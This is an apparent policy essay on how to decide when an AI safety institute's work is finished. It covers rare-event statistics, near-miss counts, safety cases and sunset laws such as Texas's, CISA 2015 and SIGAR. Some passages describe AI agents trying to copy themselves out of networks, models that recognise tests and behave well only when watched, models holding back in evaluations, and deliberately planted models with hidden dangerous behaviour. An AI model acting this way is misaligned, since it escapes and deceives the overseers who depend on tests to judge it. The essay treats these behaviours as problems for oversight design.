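A period of years without a catastrophe, the obvious criterion for the worst AI dangers, can establish little about whether those dangers are over. Running the polio arithmetic in reverse shows why.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of one clean year is 1 − p, and the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. If *p* were high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. By the usual convention, a record rules out any value of *p* that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest yearly risk that the record can't rule out:

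p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1% |

Five years without a catastrophe, the full term in the American bill, would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 45%. The actual risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't show that. It would take 299 clean years to bring the upper limit below 1% a year, and even a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would be alarming.

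Counting months instead of years does not lower the limit on the yearly risk. Sixty clean months give a limit of about 4.9% a month, but over twelve months that adds up to 45%, the same limit that five clean years give. Counting deployments of AI systems doesn't help either if the number per year stays the same.

The calculation also overstates what a clean record shows, because it assumes that the risk stays constant. Companies release new frontier models every few months, and each release can change the risk. If a new model were so different that the old record no longer applied, its first clean half-year would count as a single period. With *n* equal to 1, the formula rules out only risks above 95%.

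The formula also assumes that periods are independent of each other and that people would notice a catastrophe. A slow one, such as a gradual loss of human control, might go unnoticed for years. A catastrophe that killed everybody would leave nobody to record it, so people looking back will never find one in the record.

No institution will last long enough to show from outcomes alone that it has succeeded in preventing rare catastrophes, but a single catastrophe would show that it has failed. A charter should therefore include such a catastrophe as a condition for failure. Outcomes are a much better criterion for success with common harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, because there are enough cases each month to show a real decline.

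### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers faced this question decades ago. Regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Even at that rate, a single system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show in advance that complex software was that reliable.

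In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer with no useful prior knowledge who sees a program run for a time *t* without failing would give it an even chance of running for another *t*. To give the program even odds of running for a billion hours, such an observer would first need to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

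Applied to AI, the same formula gives a lower risk than the table does, because it estimates the chance of a failure next year rather than the highest risk consistent with the record. After five years without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge would put next year's risk at one in six, or 17%. That estimate would fall to 1% only after 99 years without a failure. By either method, a five-year mandate is far too short to show a risk that low.

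Someone who doesn't start from complete ignorance, and has good reasons to think that AI catastrophes are very unlikely, doesn't need 99 years of reassurance. But nearly all of that person's confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the years without a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Similarly, two people who disagree about AI risk at the start of an institute's mandate could both watch five years pass without a catastrophe and reasonably go on disagreeing.

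Littlewood and Strigini also examined the other evidence that engineers use. A good record with earlier products helps a little. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After five safe models in a row from the same company, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of being safe, assuming it is the same sort of product. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real software. Combining several kinds of evidence allows a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it would still fall well short of what regulators wanted.

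Changes to software make it harder to show that a problem is over. An engineer who fixes one fault may introduce another, which could be of any severity, so only another long period without failures can show that the fix was safe. Retraining an AI model is a much bigger change than fixing a fault. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

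Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the basic message still held. Cheaper computing had allowed far more tests, and the main doubt had shifted to the test equipment, particularly whether it reproduced real conditions accurately and recognised failures. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and designers can move it by building systems that are easier to test.

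### Counting near misses

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, an institute could count near misses, such as an AI agent's attempt to copy itself out of a company's network that only the last safeguard stopped. Suppose there were 12 such attempts in one year and three in a later year, with equally thorough monitoring. The underlying rate would probably have fallen, because if it had stayed the same, a drop at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Showing a similar fall in the rate of catastrophes would take centuries without one.

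The count of near misses can't be used to calculate the risk of an actual catastrophe. Doctors can estimate the number of type 1 polio infections from the number of paralysed patients because they know that roughly one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Nobody knows how many near misses there are for each AI catastrophe, and nobody could measure that ratio without living through several catastrophes. A falling count therefore shows that safety is improving, but not whether it is good enough.

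The other difficulty is underreporting. A company that expects punishment for each near miss has the same incentive to hide them as those Indian health officers had to hide cases, and its count could fall to zero while its systems became more dangerous. A rising count may be good news if it reflects better reporting. Borno reported 614 children with sudden paralysis in 2016, up from 354 the year before, which Nnadi and colleagues attributed to better surveillance and access. An institute would need to protect or reward companies that report near misses, and send its own staff to check a sample of their records.

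### Tests that are known to find what they look for

Repeated testing is stronger evidence when the institute knows how often its tests find a danger that is present. An institute could adapt the method of the pockmark surveys to measure this. A separate team would train some models to have hidden dangerous behaviour and mix them in with ordinary models, without telling the testers which is which. The share of planted models that the testers catch is an estimate of their detection rate.

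The zero-event formula applies here too, with misses in place of catastrophes. If the testers caught all 20 planted models, they could still be missing up to 14% of such models in the long run. To show that they miss less than 1%, they would have to catch 299 planted models without a miss. The same standard for catastrophes required 299 years without one, but an institute might manage 299 trials in a year or two.

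Knowing the detection power of a test also lets an institution decide in advance how much testing is enough. If one round of tests catches 60% of dangerous models, three independent rounds would miss only 6.4%, and five would miss about 1%. But rounds that use the same methods may not be independent. They may all miss the same models, just as months of surveillance in Nigeria missed the settlements that nobody could enter. Using different methods helps, though less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

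Planted models also show only whether a test team can find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. A team that catches every planted fault could still miss a new kind of danger in a model more capable than any of the planted ones. Institutes would therefore have to renew the planted models as often as they replace worn-out tests.

### A safety argument with its assumptions written down

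A structured safety argument, which engineers often call a *safety case*, starts from a specific claim, such as "this AI agent can't cause a catastrophe while the company uses it for research". The company then sets out its evidence and every assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. An institute can use a safety case to decide when its work is complete if it specifies beforehand which assumptions need to hold and what would refute each one.

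The smallpox declaration was in effect an argument of this sort. It rested on three assumptions that scientists could check separately: that the virus lived in no animal, that infections without symptoms were rare and didn't spread, and that searchers would have found any visible cases within two years. The first assumption was false for yellow fever. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission proposed eradicating that disease worldwide in 1915, but the goal collapsed in the 1930s, when researchers realised that animals carried the virus too.

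Writing down assumptions lets critics challenge the weakest one instead of arguing about whether AI is "safe" in general, and it makes rough calculations possible. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that each assumption is true and, to be cautious, treating the system as if it fails whenever an assumption is false. An argument can be weak as a whole even if every step looks solid. If it depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false.

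Forty per cent is an upper limit in this example, since a false assumption won't always lead to a disaster. But the 95% figures would often be guesses. In 2015, for example, it must have seemed safe to assume that Nigeria's unreachable communities were too small to sustain polio. The company that wants to release the model also usually writes the safety argument, so the institute needs people who can challenge it and enough access to check the evidence themselves.

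Sometimes it is better to reduce how much certainty a decision requires. British nuclear regulators, as Littlewood and Strigini describe, did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed better protection had to add separate safety systems. An AI institute could likewise refuse to assume that any single safeguard is nearly perfect, and ask whether the others would prevent a catastrophe if it failed.

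Of these substitutes, near-miss counts can show a trend, planted models can show how strong the evidence from a clean test is, and a safety argument can show what else must be true for a clean test to mean safety. A criterion for deciding that a serious AI danger is over probably needs all three, because a company could satisfy any one of them while the danger remained. Even together, they support only a claim about particular models used in a particular way.

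### Weak searches and models that recognise a test

A clean result is most misleading when the search was weak and readers aren't told. A safety institute might test only the models that companies choose to share, or only for the few days before a release. It could then truthfully report that it found nothing, as Nigeria's surveillance system did for 23 months. The institute should report what it did not test, including models that companies use only internally, as prominently as what it tested. A criterion could also require testers to cover a minimum share of all frontier models before any clean result counts, as the smallpox teams had to cover a minimum share of the population.

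A further problem for AI testing is that a model may behave well because it detects a test, and behave differently when it doesn't detect one. Smallpox posed no real equivalent, because the virus couldn't detect efforts to find it. By 2026 evaluators had repeatedly found frontier models writing, during a test, that the situation looked like a test. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict a program's reliability only if the tests resemble its real use. If a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each, the tests don't meet that condition, however realistic they look to people.

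More testing doesn't catch dangerous models that recognise every test and behave perfectly throughout. If each round of tests catches 60% of dangerous models, five independent rounds miss only 1%. But if one dangerous model in five recognises every test, and each round catches 60% of the rest, five rounds miss about 21% of dangerous models and a thousand rounds still miss 20%. An institute that ignored this possibility would report almost complete confidence in its results.

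Some test results are informative even if the model recognises the test. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew that the network was a simulation. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may be holding back. In tests of behaviour rather than ability, even a bad result can be ambiguous, since a model might act recklessly because it believes the scenario is not real. That is still worrying, because a model could also mistake a real situation for a test.

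Evaluators can count how often models mention that they suspect a test, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. A better check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary use, where companies and their customers permit this. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test to see whether the behaviour changes. Another team should train some of the planted models to behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the testers can't catch those models, the institute has no good reason to treat a clean behavioural test as evidence that the danger is over.

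## Setting an end date and choosing who decides

An end date has to leave enough time to collect the evidence. The illustrative criterion for companies' monitoring of their AI agents, for example, requires good results in every quarter for two years. If the testers take six months to set up, the judge takes six months to review the results and the legislature takes a year to pass a law, the process lasts four years. One bad quarter at the end of the testing would restart the two-year count and extend the process to six years. A five-year mandate, like the one in the June 2026 American bill, would allow only one attempt.

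Drafters can choose between four kinds of clock, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Clock | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The body or law ends | A US law on sharing information about cyberattacks |
| Review with no automatic ending | It continues | The EU's reviews of its AI Office |
| Expiry unless renewed after a review | It ends, but only after someone has assessed it | State agencies in Texas |
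| Observable quantity | It ends when the quantity reaches a set level | The US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction |

A review with no automatic ending is the weakest of these, but drafters can make it stronger than the EU's version, which covers only whether the AI Office needs to grow. In Nebraska, a legislative committee evaluates boards and commissions and must recommend whether to terminate, continue or modify each one, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. The legislature can ignore the recommendation, but the committee must at least consider closure.

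### Colorado's law and its imitators

Colorado passed the first American sunset law in 1976. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989) describes the law's aim as ending regulation that was not necessary to protect the public. Sunset laws usually combine a threat to eliminate a body with guidelines for reviewing its performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*.

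Medical and health groups united to oppose the Colorado bill that March, according to an index of local newspapers at the Denver Public Library. The index doesn't include their reasons. They may have worried about patients, but licensing boards also keep competitors out of a profession, so its members can lose money when their regulator closes. An industry therefore may not always want less regulation.

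By 1982, 36 states had some version of a sunset law. The results were mixed, and some states later repealed or substantially changed their laws. South Dakota had already suspended its law in 1979. By 2009, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming had repealed theirs, according to a table from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Legislators may have had reasons other than protecting useless agencies, because reviews take up staff and legislative time even when the body under review is obviously needed.

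Colorado's sunset law, which is still in force, limits a new advisory committee to ten years unless the legislature continues it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process* (2025). In the year before its end date, the committee must report its spending, its members' attendance, its proposals and their results, and explain why it should continue. State officials then analyse its performance.

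After the first renewal, Colorado's legislature may let the committee continue indefinitely without setting another end date. A single review makes sense for a body whose usefulness will be clear after ten years. It would not suit an AI safety institute well, because the models the institute tests in its tenth year will have little in common with those it tested in its first.

### The Texas commission

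Texas passed its own sunset law in 1977 and created a permanent body, the Sunset Advisory Commission, to run the reviews. According to the commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, each agency has an end date in law and closes on that date unless legislators pass a new law to keep it open, usually for 12 more years. The commission's staff evaluate the agency and recommend changes. The commission then hears public testimony and agrees on proposals, and the legislature makes the final decision.

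Ten of the 12 members of Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission are legislators. The lieutenant governor appoints five senators and a member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public, according to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2026). Legislators serve for four years and public members for two, and the chair passes between the two chambers every two years. The commission is in effect part of the legislature, with expert staff. It is fairly independent of the agencies, but two politicians choose all its members.

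The Sunset Advisory Commission reports that its reviews have led to 42 agencies being abolished and another 54 being consolidated since 1977. *Understanding the Sunset Advisory Commission in Texas*, by the advocacy group Texas Policy Research, says more than 500 agencies have been reviewed. That figure must include repeat reviews, since only about 130 bodies come under the law, so fewer than one review in 11 has ended in abolition. The group complains that the commission often merges weak agencies when it should abolish them. That may be right, but the rate of abolition would also be low if most of the agencies were still needed.

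The commission estimates a positive fiscal impact of about $1 billion since 1977, or roughly $20 million a year, which looks modest in a state that now spends well over $100 billion a year. The estimate also comes from the commission itself, which has a reason to show that its reviews are worthwhile. Savings are therefore a weaker argument for copying Texas than the fact that someone with staff and a deadline has to find out what each agency does.

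An AI safety institute could use the Texas procedure, but with an interval shorter than 12 years. Twelve years before 2026, nobody had built a modern large language model, and on that schedule the technology could change completely several times between reviews.

### Eleven New Deal bodies with an end date

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) provides the most direct test of whether end dates shorten the lives of organisations. It studied 63 federal organisations created between 1933 and 1936 under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The 11 with a sunset clause (an official cutoff date or a fixed budget) lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the other 52.

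The eight-year gap may reflect other differences between the two groups rather than the effect of sunset clauses. Boin and colleagues therefore also estimated each organisation's risk of closure in a given year, taking account of its structure and type, which party held power, unemployment and other factors. In their fullest model, a sunset clause multiplied the risk by about 1.7, but this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published figures, runs from about 0.7 to 4, so the data are compatible with a clause that quadruples the risk and with one that reduces it by about 30%.

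Boin and colleagues found no apparent statistical association between an end date and how long an agency lasts. This doesn't prove that sunset clauses have no effect, because 11 organisations are too few to detect even a fairly large one. But the averages show that an end date doesn't guarantee a short life, since few people in the 1930s can have expected temporary bodies to last more than twenty years.

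Boin and colleagues suggest several reasons why organisations might outlast their end dates. Critics may leave a body alone because they think it is certain to close. Its staff may work harder to show that it is indispensable, or find it a new mission before the date arrives. Some end dates may also have been symbolic, included to reassure sceptics while the organisation was being set up. These are guesses, but if the first is right, an end date could reduce scrutiny rather than encourage it.

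In the same study, the eight organisations that provided relief from poverty and unemployment lasted only 8.1 years on average, against 31.3 for the rest. Boin and colleagues think that these eight closed because the worst hardship had passed, and that sunset clauses had little to do with it. Eight cases are very few, but they suggest that governments can close a body when its problem visibly shrinks. The risk of losing control of AI is much harder to see than unemployment, so an AI safety institute would depend more on a written criterion for closing.

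### A deadline that led to three short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows what can happen when an end date isn't tied to need. The Act lets companies share signs of cyberattacks with each other and with the US government, and protects them from some lawsuits and from antitrust liability when they do. Congress set it to expire after ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

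The ten years ended on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. The Act lapsed for six weeks, until Congress renewed it on 12 November, but only to 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days during another partial shutdown. On 3 February the president signed a spending bill that extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that this extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, which companies could not have known when they shared information during the gaps.

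Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that another stopgap spending law in September 2026 moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that the December date still stood. Every extension since the original ten years ran out has lasted less than eight months.

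Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that the Act has become unnecessary. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, and banks and utilities were among the industries that asked for the same renewal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

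That amendment has nothing to do with whether companies still need protection when they report attacks. An expiry date gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal, and they can use it for any purpose. It also gives lobbyists a reason to return at each renewal. If Congress had let the Act continue by default, Paul would have needed a majority to change it.

The date didn't make Congress examine the Act more closely either. The Congressional Research Service had set out questions worth asking, such as whether to require some companies to share information and whether to extend the definitions, which don't specifically cover AI. Congress has instead moved the date in spending bills, and by October 2026 it had not updated the definitions. Texas's dates lead to closer examination because commission staff have to review the agency before anyone votes.

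The harm so far seems limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in how much they share. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and said the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. This is one person's impression, and organisations that never started sharing would be hard to count.

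EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that on 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Act that already provides some of that protection was due to expire 29 days later.

### Why the Civil Aeronautics Board closed on time

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set an end date for each power. The board lost its authority over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and it closed at the start of 1985. It was an independent commission, a type of agency that usually lasts longer than others. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis,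 2004) cites the board's end as one of several cases that give reason to doubt how much such independence protects an agency.

Congress made the important decision more than six years before the board closed, when it concluded that competition would serve passengers better than government control of fares. By the time it closed, the board had lost most of its work, so keeping it open would have been hard to justify. Its remaining duties, such as subsidies for flights to small towns, went to the Department of Transportation.

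Congress also left aircraft safety with another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, which continued its work after the board closed. If one agency had been responsible for both fares and safety, closing it would have been much riskier. An AI safety institute often has both finite programmes and standing functions, so its charter should give them separate dates.

The comparison is limited because Congress could end price controls by deciding to stop them, but it can't end the danger from AI that way. A timetable like the board's would suit tasks that a government chooses to take on, such as running a research grant scheme, better than protection against a risk it doesn't control.

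### An office that would close when the money ran low

Congress tried to tie closure to need when it created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to audit American reconstruction spending and investigate fraud. The law required the office to continue until 180 days after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million, according to SIGAR's *Fiscal Year 2025 OMB Budget Submission* (2023). This was sensible because an auditor has less to do as the money runs out, and accountants can measure how much is left.

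The reconstruction effort collapsed when the Taliban took over in August 2021, but $1.70 billion in appropriations remained unspent in July 2023, nearly seven times the threshold. SIGAR also counted $3.5 billion of frozen Afghan central bank reserves, because President Biden had made them available to help the Afghan people and the law covered money "otherwise made available" for reconstruction. This brought the total to more than twenty times the threshold.

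Congress also kept adding money. In the three fiscal years to September 2024, the government paid out about $3.45 billion from civilian aid accounts, but Congress put in $3.33 billion, so the balance fell by only about $120 million (SIGAR, 2024). SIGAR projected that $1.21 billion would remain at the end of that period. At the same rate of decline, the balance would have taken about 24 more years to reach the threshold.

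The inspector general, John Sopko, eventually recommended closing the office by 30 September 2025 because of the Taliban takeover and the fall in American aid. Only Congress could authorise the closure, according to Amu TV's *US inspector general recommends ending Afghanistan oversight*. In November 2024, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Sunsetting the Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction Act* (2024), which would have replaced the money trigger with an end date of 31 January 2026.

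Congress then set the same date in its annual defence act, according to Lawfare. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), its last major publication, lists 171 criminal convictions from the office's investigations and at least $26 billion in wasted funds. SIGAR closed on schedule. Its website is no longer active, but the Modern War Institute's *The SIGAR Project* hosts a copy of the report.

The trigger therefore never did the job Congress had designed it for, but it was still of some use. After American troops withdrew, the State Department refused to give SIGAR some information, arguing that the office no longer had authority over the aid. SIGAR called this unlawful, and it could cite a rule that tied its end date to unspent money and did not mention troops. Without that rule, the department would have had a stronger case for ending the audits while billions of dollars remained unspent.

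An AI safety institute could use a similar trigger for a special programme. For example, a programme to improve companies' monitoring of AI agents could close 180 days after eight good quarters in a row. SIGAR's experience suggests some precautions. The charter should define the quantity used in the trigger narrowly enough to prevent arguments over what it includes, and someone other than the institute or the companies should do the counting. The charter should also set a date by which the legislature must review the trigger, in case events make it meaningless.

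A charter could also require an early review of the mandate whenever frontier models exceed a specified level on a named test. If AI abilities improved much faster than the drafters expected, waiting for the scheduled review could leave an institute with outdated tasks for years. The early review could lead to a longer mandate.

### What each possible judge stands to gain

Even the best method for deciding when an institution should end is little help if the people applying it have a reason to misapply it. Every judge has interests, so the practical aim is to choose several whose interests differ and give each the part of the decision it is best able to make.

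| Judge | Main strength | What it could gain by continuing | What it could gain by closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | Knows the tests and their weaknesses | Budgets, jobs and influence | Little, except for leaders who want to finish on a success |
| Its parent ministry | Knows the costs and the alternatives | Control of a prestigious body | Savings, and fewer embarrassing warnings |
| The legislature | Can accept a risk on the public's behalf | Something to bargain with at each renewal | Credit for cutting spending |
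| A standing review commission | Has experience of many reviews | Good relations with the bodies it reviews | Evidence that its reviews save money |
| A one-off expert panel | Understands the science | Grants and contracts from the institute | Work or funding from AI companies |

An institute's leader may be willing to recommend closing it, as Sopko did with SIGAR. But by then most of the money had gone, staff were leaving, and a Senate committee had already asked for a plan to close the office by September 2025. An AI safety institute whose staff still had interesting models to test would probably find it harder to recommend its own closure. It should provide the evidence, including results that count against its own view, and let others decide whether its mandate should end.

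A parent ministry can compare an institute with other uses of public money, but it may want to avoid bad news about a technology it promotes. Whether or not the institute has met its criterion, a minister could close it to save money, or keep it open because closing it after an incident would look reckless.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, but they are much less suited to judging whether a test result is sound. The 2015 Act also shows how easily one member can hold up a decision that most of the others support. A standing commission can help with the timetable and the staff work, but one that reviews everything from barbers' licences to prisons would have to hire people who understand AI.

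A one-off panel can recruit those people for a few months. Its weakness is that many of them will have worked for or received money from an AI company, or will hope to, and others will have built careers on warning about AI. The smallpox commissions invited members from countries that would suffer if the disease was wrongly declared gone. An AI panel could likewise include people from banks, hospitals or electricity companies, who would bear some of the harm if the panel's reassurance was mistaken.

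### AI companies and the price of access

AI companies can influence all of these judges, even though they are not judges themselves. They generally prefer less scrutiny because tests take up staff time and can produce bad news just before a launch. A company could sponsor research by panel members, lobby legislators, or offer ministers an investment that depends on a favorable policy.

Companies could also have reasons to want a weak institute renewed. If it tests models for free and has no power to stop a release, a company can cite the tests as a sign that it acts responsibly and argue that a regulator with legal powers is unnecessary. A company's support for renewal is therefore no better evidence that an institute is useful than its opposition would be that the institute is not.

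An institute that relies on voluntary access to models might warn loudly about AI in general to protect its budget while going easy on particular products to keep its access. This pattern would be hard to spot in an annual report, so the judge should see the test results for each model, with protection for trade secrets and dangerous details.

The judge also needs a rule for companies that refuse to share their models. Otherwise, a company could withhold its models until the institute had nothing useful to report, then argue that the institute was a waste of money. A charter could specify that a model the institute could not test never counts as a good result. Companies should be able to give evidence and correct factual mistakes, but they should not appoint any of the judges or see the verdict in time to bargain over it.

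### Protecting the judge

Governments have some standard ways to make decision-makers harder to pressure. Lewis describes several that Congress has used for independent agencies, including fixed terms for leaders and limits on how many of them may belong to the same party. In 1938, Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways because, he said, "Transportation should be no political football." Fixed terms would also help on an AI review commission, provided they don't all end in the same year.

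A later majority can change the law that creates these protections. That is hard in the United States, where a bill usually needs more than a bare majority to pass, but much easier in a parliamentary system like Britain's. Lewis cites research that found formal protections less effective in such systems for that reason. Publicity might work better in Britain. If the judge has to publish its verdict before ministers respond, they can still overrule it, but they have to do it publicly.

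An expert panel could reasonably decide whether the evidence meets the criterion, and the legislature could then decide what to do about it. The panel would answer a factual question, such as whether companies' monitoring missed fewer than 1% of staged attacks in every quarter. The legislature might still keep a programme that has met its criterion, perhaps because a new danger has appeared, but it could not truthfully describe the old task as unfinished. A standing commission could choose the panel under a published rule and make sure both decisions happened on time.

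### Who has to prove what

Evidence about AI will often be inconclusive, and whether a programme continues will then depend on who bears the burden of proof. The programme stays open if those who want to close it must prove their case, and closes if the burden is on those who want to continue it.

The right burden depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the danger remains, *L* the expected loss from closing a programme while it remains, and *W* the waste from continuing after it has gone. Closing makes sense if the expected loss is smaller than the expected waste:

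p × L < (1 − p) × W

Rearranging gives a threshold for *p*:

p < W / (W + L)

If wrongly closing the programme would be 19 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the judge should close it only when the chance that the danger remains is below 1/20, or 5%. Nigeria's 23 months without polio, which left about a 15% chance that the virus had survived, would not have been enough. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

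The formula is mainly useful for making people say whether they disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be or about how much an institute could do to prevent it. It won't settle either disagreement, because nobody can measure *L* precisely for such a catastrophe. The formula also shows why one burden of proof shouldn't apply to everything an institute does.

Testing new models is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, so anyone who wants to stop it should have to show that the tests are no longer useful. A power to halt a model's release does more harm if kept by mistake, because it could block useful products and let officials pressure companies they dislike. The case for making officials regularly justify that power again is therefore stronger, though if the danger it addresses is large enough, the formula could still support keeping it. Work on a finite task, such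 as writing a first test standard, should end when the task is done unless someone can explain what remains to do.

The judge should also have three possible verdicts: met, not met and unable to tell. Without the third, a panel that had seen too few models would have to pretend to know the answer. A judge who returns "unable to tell" should state what evidence is missing and who failed to provide it. If the institute ran too few tests, that counts against it, but if a company refused access, closing the programme would reward the company for refusing.

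### If nobody decides

A default determines what happens when nobody reaches a decision, whether because an election intervenes or because one committee chair won't allow a vote, while a burden of proof applies once a judge is considering the evidence. The 2015 Act was set to expire by default, and it lapsed twice although nearly everyone involved wanted to keep it. Britain's AI Security Institute has no end date, so it continues by default until a minister decides otherwise.

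For protective work such as testing, a short automatic extension is safer than either. The institute could continue for a year on the same budget and keep the legal protections for companies' information, but take on no new tasks. An unrelated dispute then couldn't stop this work overnight, and the freeze on new tasks would give the institute's supporters a reason to want a proper decision.

But automatic extensions can become routine. After several, an institute would have the same problem as the companies that rely on the 2015 Act, because good researchers and cautious companies don't like to make plans with a body that might close within months. The charter could allow one extension and require a recorded vote, before it ends, on a bill that deals only with the institute. No legislature can bind its successors to that rule, but members who broke it would have to explain why.

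## Ending the work without losing the protection

An institution that has finished its main task can still leave the public less safe if it closes before others take over its residual functions, the duties that outlast that task. Governments and donors have often cut malaria programmes without making sure anyone could continue the work.

### Malaria after the spraying stopped

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the published literature for places where malaria had risen again, over more than one season, after control measures had reduced it. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Of these, 68 (91%) were attributed at least partly to a weakened control programme, most often because of a lack of money. Resistance to drugs or insecticides was a reported factor in only 24.

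Some malaria programmes lost their support because they were working. Foreign donors phased out their malaria aid to Thailand in 1970, after the share of positive blood tests had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years it was 8%. Sri Lanka had 2.8 million cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963. Officials then stopped spraying houses, as WHO advised for areas where the disease had apparently stopped spreading, and in 1969 the country had 538,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. The better a programme works, the less people see of the disease, and the easier it is to cut the budget.

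Handing work to a new owner preserves the protection only if the new owner can pay for it. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with WHO's support cut the share of people infected with malaria to 2% or less. In 1957 the local government took over the cost, which was as large as the district's entire health budget. The government ended the spraying, and by 1959 malaria had risen sharply.

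Cohen and colleagues started from resurgences and looked back at their causes, so the 91% figure doesn't show how often malaria returns when a programme weakens. Of the 50 programmes they mention that had eliminated malaria, only four appear in their list of resurgences, so elimination can last.

The evidence on causes is thin too. Only 45 of the 273 causal claims came with any in-depth analysis, though 27 of those 45 also pointed to weakened programmes. Several of the researchers worked for an organisation with funding to help countries sustain malaria control, which gave them a stake in the conclusion. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* found few published studies, and no randomised trials, of what happens when countries cut back mosquito control.

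Still, the cause of resurgence is well understood. Spraying suppresses malaria but does not change the climate, the mosquitoes' habitat or the quality of people's houses, so the disease tends to return to its old level when the spraying stops. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* adds that resurgence is not inevitable if a programme has achieved a lasting fall in transmission or much better access to treatment.

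Before closing an AI safety institute, a government could ask whether AI companies would keep running its tests. Some of the protection might survive if companies have built the tests into their own routines, but probably not if they run them only because the institute asks. The danger could also return at a higher level than before, because AI has no fixed natural level of danger and models keep improving while an institute is closed.

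### What Congress lost with its technology office

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Republicans closed in 1995, is a less deadly example. Congress had created it because members felt "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies, as Representative Chuck Mosher put it in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In its last year it had about 200 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Technology Assessment* (2007).

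Critics said that the office was slow, that some of its reports were biased, and above all that it duplicated work other bodies could do. Another argument was about cost. AIP quoted Representative Amo Houghton, who supported the office, on the "popular reason" for closing it: "We can no longer afford OTA." None of these arguments implied that Congress no longer needed advice about technology.

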